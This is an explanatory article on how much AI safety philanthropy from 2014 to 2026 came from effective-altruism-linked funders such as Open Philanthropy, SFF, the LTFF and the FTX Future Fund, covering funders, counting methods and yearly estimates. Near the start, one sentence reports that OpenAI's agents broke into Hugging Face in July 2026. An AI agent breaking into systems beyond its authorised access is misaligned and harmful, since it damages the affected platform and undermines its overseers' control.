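# How much of AI safety philanthropy comes from effective altruism: the estimates from 2014 to 2026

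## What the share measures and who the main funders are

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and directs money and careers to them. Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Donors in the movement have funded malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, and since the mid-2010s they have also funded AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harmful outcomes from AI systems. Most tallies of AI safety funding count only work meant to prevent catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI. This work includes research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and proposals for regulating the companies that build the systems.

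Funding ties AI safety closely to EA, though a person can work on AI safety without any interest in EA. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe EA as influential and even dominant in philanthropy for AI risk, and name Open Philanthropy as the main grantmaker. They also report a complaint by the scholars Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson that the field is a "near-monoculture".

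Who pays for AI safety became a political question in September 2026, when leading voices in the Trump administration began attacking EA, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). They accused the movement of promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). In October a student newspaper, the Stanford Review, ran Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), which alleged that a network of philanthropies, nonprofits and political committees had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. A few weeks later, Williams made nearly the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026).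 Both complaints assume that EA has a lot of influence in the field. People can count EA's share of the field's money, at least roughly, but that count doesn't show what effect the money has on anyone's conclusions.

The question also matters for practical reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, was among the investigators. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026).

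Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published shortly before the organisation took that name, conceded that the organisation and its largest donor were "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. The organisation wanted other funders to correct its blind spots and make their own bets, and admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work. Concentrated funding is a further problem for policy groups, because a right-of-centre group is more persuasive when it has right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy is more persuasive when it has European ones. Many of the organisation's main grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source.

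### The main funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly distributes money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Tuna and Moskovitz work closely with Coefficient Giving on their grants.

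The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune at Skype. It calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications, has independent assessors evaluate them, and sends recommendations to donors, who decide where to give.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations from individuals with grants from larger funders, including Open Philanthropy. It started in 2017 under the Centre for Effective Altruism and closed in August 2026. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* names the Transformative AI Fund as the LTFF's replacement.

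Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give more than $1 million a year. These donors either give directly to the organisations Longview recommends or put money into Longview's own funds, such as the Frontier AI Fund.

### The ratio and the four choices behind it

The EA-linked share is a fraction:

*EA-linked share = money for AI safety from donors or funds tied to effective altruism ÷ all philanthropic money for AI safety in the same period*

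If EA-linked donors gave $60 million of the $100 million in AI safety philanthropy, the share would be 60%. Any estimate of the share depends on which work counts as AI safety, which donors count as EA-linked, which money counts as philanthropy, and whether the amounts are commitments or spending.

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally with data up to 2024, uses the existential-risk definition of AI safety, which excludes work on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. A broad definition would include all of that. Campos and Schiff treat work on such present harms as a separate movement, AI ethics, but they note that people in both movements care about privacy, manipulation and independent auditing. A grant to audit AI systems could therefore count as either AI safety or AI ethics.

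EA donors concentrate on catastrophic risk, so a broad definition of AI safety adds mostly other people's money to the total, and the EA share falls. A commenter in the online discussion *What proportion of total EA funding comes from Open Philanthropy* makes the same point about EA charities in general: when the term covers more organisations, a larger share of their money seems to come from outside EA.

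The definition also affects where people look for funding. McAleese, who defines the field by existential risk, concentrates on EA funds and the leading AI companies. This is a sensible way to find much of the money quickly, but the main chart leaves out smaller funds, academic grants and most individual donations. A total built largely from EA funders' records will almost automatically show a high EA share.

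Some grants are hard to classify under any definition. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, all of which counts as AI safety if one accepts the donor's own label. Critics say the money helped speed up the technology that Open Philanthropy was worried about. Campos and Schiff recount the defenders' reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

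Governments and companies also pay for AI safety work, but not all of that money counts as philanthropy. McAleese lists them separately from the main funds, and estimates what companies spend on their safety teams by multiplying a guessed headcount by a typical salary and roughly doubling the result for overheads. Few people would call a company's payroll philanthropy. OpenAI's offer in December 2023 of $10 million in grants to outside researchers is harder to classify, since the money left the company as a gift. Other programmes mix public and private money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. A count of philanthropy should include only the $5 million.

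The EA-linked share can be based on commitments, which are money promised in a given year, often for several years, or on spending, which is what recipients use in that year. In 2021 Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. Suppose this was the only EA-linked money in the field and other donors gave $10 million every year. Counted as a commitment, the grant makes the EA-linked share 52% in 2021 and zero in each of the next four years. Counted as spending, spread evenly over the five years, it makes the share 18% every year. A jump in one year's commitments may therefore mean only that a large grant was made that year.

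Some promises depend on other people's donations. SFF's 2026 list includes $775,000 from Tallinn for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, plus a matching pledge of up to $1,426,000. Counting the full pledge nearly triples the size of that entry. Other promises are never paid, as happened when the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

### Which donors count as EA-linked

Three tests are in use here, each wider than the last.

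| Whose money it is | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | yes | yes | yes |
| Individual donors, through the LTFF | yes | yes | yes |
| Another donor, on the advice of Longview or Open Philanthropy | no | yes | yes |
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | no | no | yes |
| A foundation with no tie to EA donors or advisers | no | no | no |

The narrow test counts Good Ventures and the funds that EA organisations run. The middle test adds directed money, which a donor gives on another organisation's advice or through its fund. This test includes Longview because of its roots in EA. Open Philanthropy also granted Longview about $15.2 million towards its running costs in October 2024.

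Directed money is the hardest kind to track. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. In this field it usually advised donors on their own giving rather than pooling their money, so their gifts may not appear in its list of grants. The gifts also do not always follow Good Ventures' preferences, because some of the advice concerns groups that Good Ventures has declined to fund. Open Philanthropy gave certain conservative policy groups as an example of a poor fit for Good Ventures.

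It is hard to decide whether to count Tallinn as an EA funder, and enough money goes through SFF for the decision to affect the estimated share. *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the page for a session at an EA conference, introduces Tallinn as someone who "has been an effective altruist for many years". SFF and Open Philanthropy have also funded many of the same organizations, including Redwood Research, FAR AI and the Alignment Research Center. Tallinn's 2026 grants include $646,000 for the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research.

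However, SFF does not describe itself as an EA fund, and states its purpose as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Tallinn's interest in AI may also predate the name "effective altruism". The moderator of the 2018 session recalled meeting Tallinn eight years earlier at an event of the Singularity Summit, a conference series about the future of AI. Tallinn also funds some work that few would expect an EA fund to support. The 2026 list includes $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies and $250,000 for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions. The 2025 round had separate Fairness and Freedom tracks, each with its own evaluators, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

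Donors' own accounts of whether they are effective altruists would be of little use in measuring the share, although asking them would be simpler. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is reputed to have been a key figure in EA's early days but now denies any link. A contributor to *Funding diversification for mid-large EA organizations* guesses that most people who donate through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, don't think of themselves as part of the EA community. Counting only self-described effective altruists would leave out these people's donations even when an EA fund spends them.

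The right test depends on the question. The narrow test suits a grantee worried about relying on one fortune, because Tallinn is the sort of second donor that grantee hopes to find. But it would be odd to leave Tallinn out when judging whether people with one outlook pay for most of the field.

Since 2026, SFF's money can also no longer be treated as Tallinn's alone. Moskovitz now appears beside Tallinn on many of its grants and sometimes gives far more. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, got $178,000 from Tallinn, before matching, and $3,011,000 from Moskovitz. Moskovitz's money passes even the narrow test, since it comes from the same fortune as Good Ventures.

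### Counting each dollar once

If fund A gives $10 million to fund B, and fund B grants all of it to research groups, each fund's records show $10 million going out. Adding the two amounts gives $20 million, although the research groups received only $10 million.

Double counting distorts the share as well as the total. Suppose A and B are both EA-linked, and another donor with no tie to EA gives $10 million directly to the same research groups. The true EA share is $10 million out of $20 million, or 50%. With double counting, the calculated share is $20 million out of $30 million, or 67%.

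Deleting one of the two entries removes the double counting, but the choice of entry can change the EA share. If A is EA-linked and B is not, crediting the money to A gives a share of 50%, and crediting it to B gives zero. The choice matters less for Open Philanthropy and the LTFF because both count as EA-linked under every test. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, and McAleese subtracts its grants to the LTFF from the Open Philanthropy figures. This keeps the combined EA total correct but slightly understates Open Philanthropy's funding.

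Money can pass through even more funders before a researcher spends it. *Closing the LTFF* explains that when the LTFF closed, its managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round that also includes Tallinn and Moskovitz. The rest seeded the Transformative AI Fund. A dollar from Good Ventures could therefore appear in the records of Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the new fund.

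### Where the figures come from

Grant databases are the best source for estimating the share. Open Philanthropy, SFF and EA Funds publish lists of recipients and amounts, and SFF also names the donor behind each grant. But some grants appear late and others never appear. The Transformative AI Fund, for instance, will leave sensitive grants out of its database and include them only in aggregate reports, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

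These gaps can overturn a finding. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a tally across all EA causes, tentatively concluded that EA funding was declining. Its author withdrew that conclusion after allowing for Open Philanthropy's unpublished grants, including those still awaiting publication, and adding the advisers Longview and Founders Pledge. The new figures for 2024 and 2025 were more complete but no longer comparable with those for earlier years.

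Tax filings provide some of the missing data. US nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, which lists the larger grants they made. The public copy may not show where the money came from, because a public charity can leave out its donors' names. SFF uses a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. Tax records list those grants under the charity that holds the account, so anyone using only the returns would miss Tallinn's contribution.

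Some figures appear only in announcements and interviews, and these are usually round totals for all causes. In the essay announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion so far. The introduction to Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna says the couple has given more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. Neither source gives a separate figure for AI safety.

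Trace, a database run by the crowdfunding platform Manifund, combines all this material from more than 20 sources. AI does most of the sorting by cause, and Manifund warns that the labels may be wrong. Manifund enters its own best guesses for funders that do not report their donations. The sources include the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose money is not philanthropy. They also include both SFF's grant list and a separate list of Tallinn's donations, so anyone adding up the entries has to check that the same gift does not appear twice.

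## 2014 to 2021: from two small institutes to one dominant funder

In 2014 two small institutes did almost all of the world's AI safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI, and at first aimed to hasten AI that could outdo humans at any mental task. It turned to the risks in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might harm or even exterminate humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival, including AI. Campos and Schiff trace the early money to a small group of private donors, and name the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor. Good Ventures did not yet fund AI safety and the LTFF did not exist, so the EA-linked share in 2014 was probably close to zero under the narrow test.

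### What the field spent from 2014 to 2017

Seb Farquhar made the earliest of the tallies in February 2017, for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, or CEA. Another copy appeared the same month as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations and teams that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. These are the results in millions of dollars:

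| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical work at companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical work at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| AI ethics and outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | no figure |
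| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

This table combines ethics and outreach in one row because the published table seems to have swapped their labels. The total roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016. Most of the 2015 rise came from MIRI's growth and the first company researchers. In 2016, a round of grants brought university researchers into the field.

Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety work, and others that people in the field pointed out. For organisations with several interests, Farquhar estimated what fraction of their work was relevant. The tally leaves out near-term AI policy, as well as mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, though some of that research might prove useful. These exclusions matter a great deal in a field this small. For example, the tally omits a $27 million centre that the MIT Media Lab had just announced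 and whose plans were still unclear. The centre's budget was about three times what Farquhar forecast for the whole field in 2017, though MIT presumably meant to spend the money over several years.

The company figures are the weakest part of the tally. Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time went to safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. OpenAI's $0.45 million in 2016 therefore represents one and a half researchers, and Google Brain's $0.15 million represents half of one. Google DeepMind's $1 million implies more than three researchers working all year, but most of its three or four joined only at the end of the year. The assumed cost also makes the growth look faster than it was. Several key researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to OpenAI and DeepMind, and a researcher who left a lightly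 funded nonprofit for OpenAI became about ten times as expensive in this model without necessarily getting more done.

Farquhar gave two totals for 2017: $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million above a chart. Most of the gap comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills to people in the field. CFAR had not published its 2017 finances, so the table has no figure for it, while the chart includes an assumed $1 million in spending. That leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. Farquhar called the forecast "a very loose guess", and it left out a planned centre under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

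In his tally, Farquhar recorded what each organization spent, such as FHI's $0.8 million in 2014, but not who gave it the money. Calculating the EA-linked share from these figures requires tracing the donors separately.

### Who paid for the work in 2016

The donors for 2016 are the easiest to trace because one grant round paid for much of that year's new work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Shortly afterwards, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI asked for proposals, planning to award about $6 million of Musk's money, and received nearly 300. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought too many good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The round funded 37 projects.

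Musk required FLI to pay out his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This suited three-year projects, but many applicants wanted money for only one or two years, and funding them would have left FLI unable to spend its whole budget. Open Philanthropy's contribution avoided this problem, and its staff also helped some applicants spread their projects over a longer period.

The small contribution gave Open Philanthropy a lot of influence over the round. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to fail in the first stage. Ten went through and four won grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). About eight of the 37 projects fell below the funding line before Open Philanthropy added its money, although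 FLI might have funded some of them by shrinking other grants. Eight grants went to people or groups in the EA community, who Open Philanthropy thought were fairly likely to have pursued similar projects anyway.

If Musk paid $6 million and Open Philanthropy $1.186 million, Open Philanthropy supplied 16.5% of the round. A commenter on *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (Gaensbauer, 2016) put FLI's own grant money at $5 million, which would raise Open Philanthropy's share to 19%. Open Philanthropy's account is the better source, since its staff worked on the round.

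Farquhar assumed that the winners spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, the projects funded through FLI account for about $2.3 million of the $6.56 million that the field spent in 2016. This includes $0.5 million for a new AI strategy centre at Oxford, which Farquhar listed under FHI to avoid counting it twice. Companies spent another $1.6 million on their own staff, which is not philanthropy. The remaining $4.96 million divides roughly as follows:

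| Source of the money | Spending in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, through the FLI round | $0.38 million |
| Open Philanthropy, directly to MIRI and a new Berkeley centre | $0.55 million |
| Elon Musk, through the FLI round | $1.91 million |
| Other donors, mainly to MIRI and FHI | $2.12 million |

The narrow EA-linked share for 2016 was $0.93 million out of $4.96 million, or 19%. Musk's share was about twice as large, at 39%. The calculation assumes that the two donors' shares of the funding were the same for every FLI project, and that MIRI spent all of a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy within the year. If MIRI kept some of that money for 2017, the EA-linked share was lower.

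The biggest uncertainty is the $2.12 million from other donors. Some of it probably came from people in the EA movement who gave directly to MIRI, and some of FHI's money may have been public research funding. If all of it came from EA-linked donors, the share would be 61%. Musk's money could also be classified differently, because he gave it through FLI, whose panel chose the projects with Open Philanthropy's help. If FLI is considered a grantmaker with roots in EA, his money counts as directed money, and the middle test gives 57% even if none of the other donors' money is counted as EA-linked.

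The share for 2015 depends almost entirely on whether one counts commitments or spending. Farquhar's method assigns none of the FLI grants to 2015. Organisations other than companies spent $2.58 million that year, and Musk's gift the same year was almost four times that amount. Gaensbauer thought the field had received between $5 million and $10 million in 2015, well above Farquhar's $3.28 million. The two estimates are compatible if Gaensbauer was counting the grants that FLI awarded in 2015, most of which researchers had yet to spend.

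### Open Philanthropy's first large grants

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and its grants grew quickly after the FLI round. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that this was its largest grant in the field until then. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, also helped fund the centre.

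MIRI waited longer for large grants. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 while expressing "strong reservations" about its research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*. A year later Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. FHI received $1,995,425 in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). By then Open Philanthropy was funding both of the institutes that had made up nearly the whole field in 2014.

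All of these grants were small next to the $30 million that Open Philanthropy (2017) committed to OpenAI in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures lists the same grant. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research it funded. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of money, which was less true of its other grantees in the field. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared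 a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing AI, so it is unclear how much of the $30 million to count as AI safety funding. In a forecast published a month before the grant, Farquhar estimated that OpenAI would spend $0.45 million on one and a half safety researchers in 2017. Open Philanthropy's first instalment was 22 times that amount, and larger than the forecast for the entire field shown in the table.

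Farquhar expected organisations other than companies to spend $6.99 million in 2017. Adding the full $10 million instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI brings the total to $16.99 million, of which the instalment is 59%. Counting only the $0.45 million for safety researchers reduces the grant's share to 6%. Open Philanthropy was therefore already the dominant funder in 2017 if the whole OpenAI grant counts as AI safety funding, as Open Philanthropy labelled it. Otherwise, whether it was dominant depends on its other grants, which were much smaller.

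### How one grant can distort a year

The next very large grant came in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University led by Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. This grant is easier to count as work on AI risk, since Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but its five-year term makes it harder to assign to a year. Open Philanthropy worried that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and it hoped CSET would give them better advice. It also saw a risk that CSET would draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation.

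CSET studies the security implications of emerging technologies in general, so parts of its work have little to do with extinction. Only part of the grant would count under a strict reading of the existential-risk definition.

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38,920,000 over three years. Together with the 2019 grant, these total $101.9 million, which is consistent with the more than $100 million that CSET announced for 2019 to 2025. Counted by year of commitment, the funding was $55 million in 2019, nothing in 2020 and $46.9 million in 2021. Spread evenly over the seven years, it comes to $14.6 million a year.

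A grant as large as the founding grant to CSET can shift funding totals for the whole field, because most of Open Philanthropy's grants are far smaller. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its median AI safety grant at about $257,000, and the CSET grant was more than 200 times that.

CSET also received money from outside EA. The Hewlett Foundation gave it $2 million over two years for research on AI and cybersecurity, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*. That was $1 million a year, compared with $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy's founding grant, so Open Philanthropy supplied 92% of the two donors' combined annual funding. CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder.

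### Three estimates for the end of the decade

Three researchers estimated AI safety funding for the years around 2019. Each counted something different, although their figures are often compared.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 2019 | about $40 million | Gifts from EA donors only |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk |
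| Stephen McAleese | 2014 to 2024 | grows by about $13 million a year on average | Grants by the main AI safety funds, plus some large individual gifts |

The most detailed account of method is in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in EA. 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 to 2019 because they were so uneven. It guessed that other EA donors gave a total of $30 million a year to work on the long-term future and on building the EA movement, and divided this among causes based on its impressions. It estimated that AI received about 10% of the $416 million that EA donors gave to all causes. 80,000 Hours called its figures extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved.

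Averaging reduces the distortion from large grants but does not remove it. The grants to OpenAI and CSET total $85 million, or $28.3 million a year over three years. If 80,000 Hours counted both in full, they make up 71% of its $40 million estimate for AI. The three-year average also counts CSET's grant as $18.3 million a year, although CSET had five years to spend it. Spreading that grant over five years and leaving out OpenAI's would cut the estimate to about $23 million.

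80,000 Hours counted only donors who gave explicitly as effective altruists, so its $40 million is not a total for the field. The figure still allows a rough check on Open Philanthropy's dominance. For the EA-linked share to have been only 50% in 2019, other donors would have had to give another $40 million for the same kind of work. Hewlett's grant to CSET, by comparison, was worth $1 million a year. Even on the reduced figure of $23 million, other donors would have needed 23 grants of that size. They might well have supplied half the money under a definition that includes AI ethics, since the MIT centre alone had $27 million.

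80,000 Hours also estimated the value of labour. It estimated that about 430 highly engaged effective altruists worked on AI in 2019 and guessed that each one's work was worth $100,000, for a total of $43 million, slightly more than the funding. Adding the two amounts would count some of the money twice, because grants paid many of these people's salaries.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the range of $10 million to $50 million in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports it as the amount spent on reducing AI risk in 2020. The range covers the whole field, so dividing 80,000 Hours' $40 million by it gives a share of 80% at the top of the range and 400% at the bottom. A share can't exceed 100%, so either the field spent much more than Ord's lower figure or Ord and 80,000 Hours defined the field differently.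 The high end of the range fits better with Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI and CSET, which alone came to $21 million a year when spread over their terms.

McAleese's series covers the whole period from 2014. It adds up grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and a few other funders, and counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it was awarded. Farquhar counted money when organisations spent it and included company staff, so the two series should differ even in the years they share. For example, McAleese's method counts a grant awarded in 2015 for a three-year project entirely in 2015, while Farquhar's would spread the project's cost over 2016 and later years.

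### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the LTFF

SFF began making grants in 2019 and became the field's second large funder. McAleese puts its AI safety grants since then at about $53 million, of which about $30 million came in 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for the four years from 2019 to 2022, an average of less than $6 million a year. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET was more than twice SFF's AI safety total for those four years.

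Whether Tallinn counts as an EA donor makes only a modest difference for 2019 to 2021. Suppose that Open Philanthropy and other EA donors gave $40 million a year, SFF gave $6 million and everyone else gave $10 million. The EA-linked share would be 71% without Tallinn and 82% with him, a clear majority either way. If everyone else had given $40 million, however, the share would have been 47% without Tallinn and 53% with him, so whether EA supplied most of the money would have depended on how he was classified.

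The LTFF was smaller still, spending $1.4 million across AI and other causes in all of 2020. By April 2021 it expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, and had asked SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million of that, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). McAleese subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF but mentions no such correction for SFF's, so the 2021 total may count up to $1.5 million twice. This error would be small for the field as a whole but could be a large part of the LTFF's own figure. It could also affect the narrow share, because the same dollar counts as Tallinn's when SFF gives it and as EA money when the LTFF does.

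### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In 2021 a rise in cryptocurrency prices brought the field some very large individual gifts. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4 million to MIRI, and an anonymous donor gave it another $15.6 million. The two gifts were almost three times the $6.9 million that Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI in 2016, 2017 and 2019. Open Philanthropy was no longer clearly MIRI's main source of money.

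FLI received a far larger gift that year, cryptocurrency worth $665 million. McAleese leaves it out of the chart but includes another cryptocurrency gift to FLI, worth $25 million. The omission keeps the chart readable, but the $665 million gift may have been the largest the field had ever received.

Counting the $665 million cuts the narrow EA-linked share of 2021 gifts with known amounts from 75% to 8%. Open Philanthropy gave $46.9 million to CSET and $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for an EA-linked total of $57.9 million. The two cryptocurrency donors gave $19.6 million to MIRI, which brings all the gifts to $77.5 million, or $742.5 million with the $665 million included.

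Other funders also gave money in 2021, so neither percentage is an estimate for the whole year. But including their grants could not make the EA-linked share high if the large gift is counted. Even if the field had received $200 million besides that gift, all of it from EA-linked donors, their share would have been only 23%.

Under the wide test, the same gift could raise the EA-linked share instead. That test includes donors who fund the same groups as EA grantmakers through their own channels, and FLI was one of Open Philanthropy's early grantees. If the donor of the $665 million counts for that reason, at least 77% of the money in the $200 million example is EA-linked, even if none of the rest is. The share for 2021 could therefore be a small minority or a large majority, depending on whether this one donor counts.

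There are good reasons not to count the whole $665 million as 2021 funding, or even as AI safety funding. The gift came in cryptocurrency, whose price can fall sharply before a charity sells it. FLI also works on dangers other than AI, and it passed much of the money on. The Future of Life Institute's accounts show $372.7 million in grants to other charities in 2022, when it received only $21,898 in donations, so the money must have come from earlier gifts, almost certainly this one. FLI had net assets of $11.6 million at the end of 2022, and its total assets were down to $6.35 million by 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

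A count of spending would therefore include little of the gift in 2021. It would include each part of the $372.7 million in the year when the charities that received it used it for AI safety work, if they did. A count of commitments would include the gift in 2021, at whatever FLI actually got for the cryptocurrency, and would have to exclude FLI's 2022 grants to avoid double counting.

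## 2022: the FTX Future Fund and its collapse

The cryptocurrency boom behind the large gifts of 2021 also paid for a new grantmaker. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, had set out at 20 to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible in order to donate it. In late February 2022 his FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions, according to the launch announcement (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

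Nick Beckstead ran the fund with a team of three that included William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA. The fund counts as EA-linked even under the narrow test, because people from the movement ran it and its main donor had earned the money in order to give it away. Its areas of interest included AI safety, pandemics, economic growth and EA itself.

### How the fund chose its grants

The fund spent 2022 testing ways to give away large sums quickly. In its June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, which it had found in three ways. It did not give separate AI figures for the grants its own staff found, so the table shows figures calculated by subtraction. The amounts are rounded and do not add up exactly.

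| | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting programme | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 grants, $26 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Grants found by staff | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, about $4 million |
| Total | 262 grants, $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million |

The fund's regranting programme gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. These regrantors proposed grants, and the fund checked each one for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund's rationale, given in *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), was that large funders often don't know about the best opportunities. Despite the programme's name, the money did not pass through the regrantors, so these grants cause no double counting.

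Regrantors chose the recipients of more than half of the fund's AI money, although over half of them had made no grants by June. The open call attracted more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Most of the promising applications came from people who already worked in the fund's areas of interest or belonged to the EA community. The fund had hoped to attract more founders from outside these groups.

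### What the fund announced, committed and paid

People often confuse four amounts: what the fund said it might give, what it committed, what it paid, and what recipients gave back.

| | All causes | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Announced for 2022 | at least $100 million, possibly up to $1 billion | no separate figure |
| Committed by mid-June | $132 million | $20 million |
| Committed by August | no separate figure | about $32 million |
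| Paid | total unknown | at least $10.5 million, to two recipients |
| Returned | at least $26.8 million | total unknown |

The fund thought it could spend $1 billion if it found enough good projects. By June it had passed its minimum of $100 million, and it expected to make another $25 million in grants soon.

The commitments include investments as well as gifts, such as $10 million in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. FTX itself put $500 million into Anthropic in 2021, but as a business investment, not a Future Fund grant. Counting it as philanthropy would add more than 15 times the amount the fund committed to AI safety. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, which helped them repay customers, according to Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024).

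The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, writing that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

### The AI safety grants

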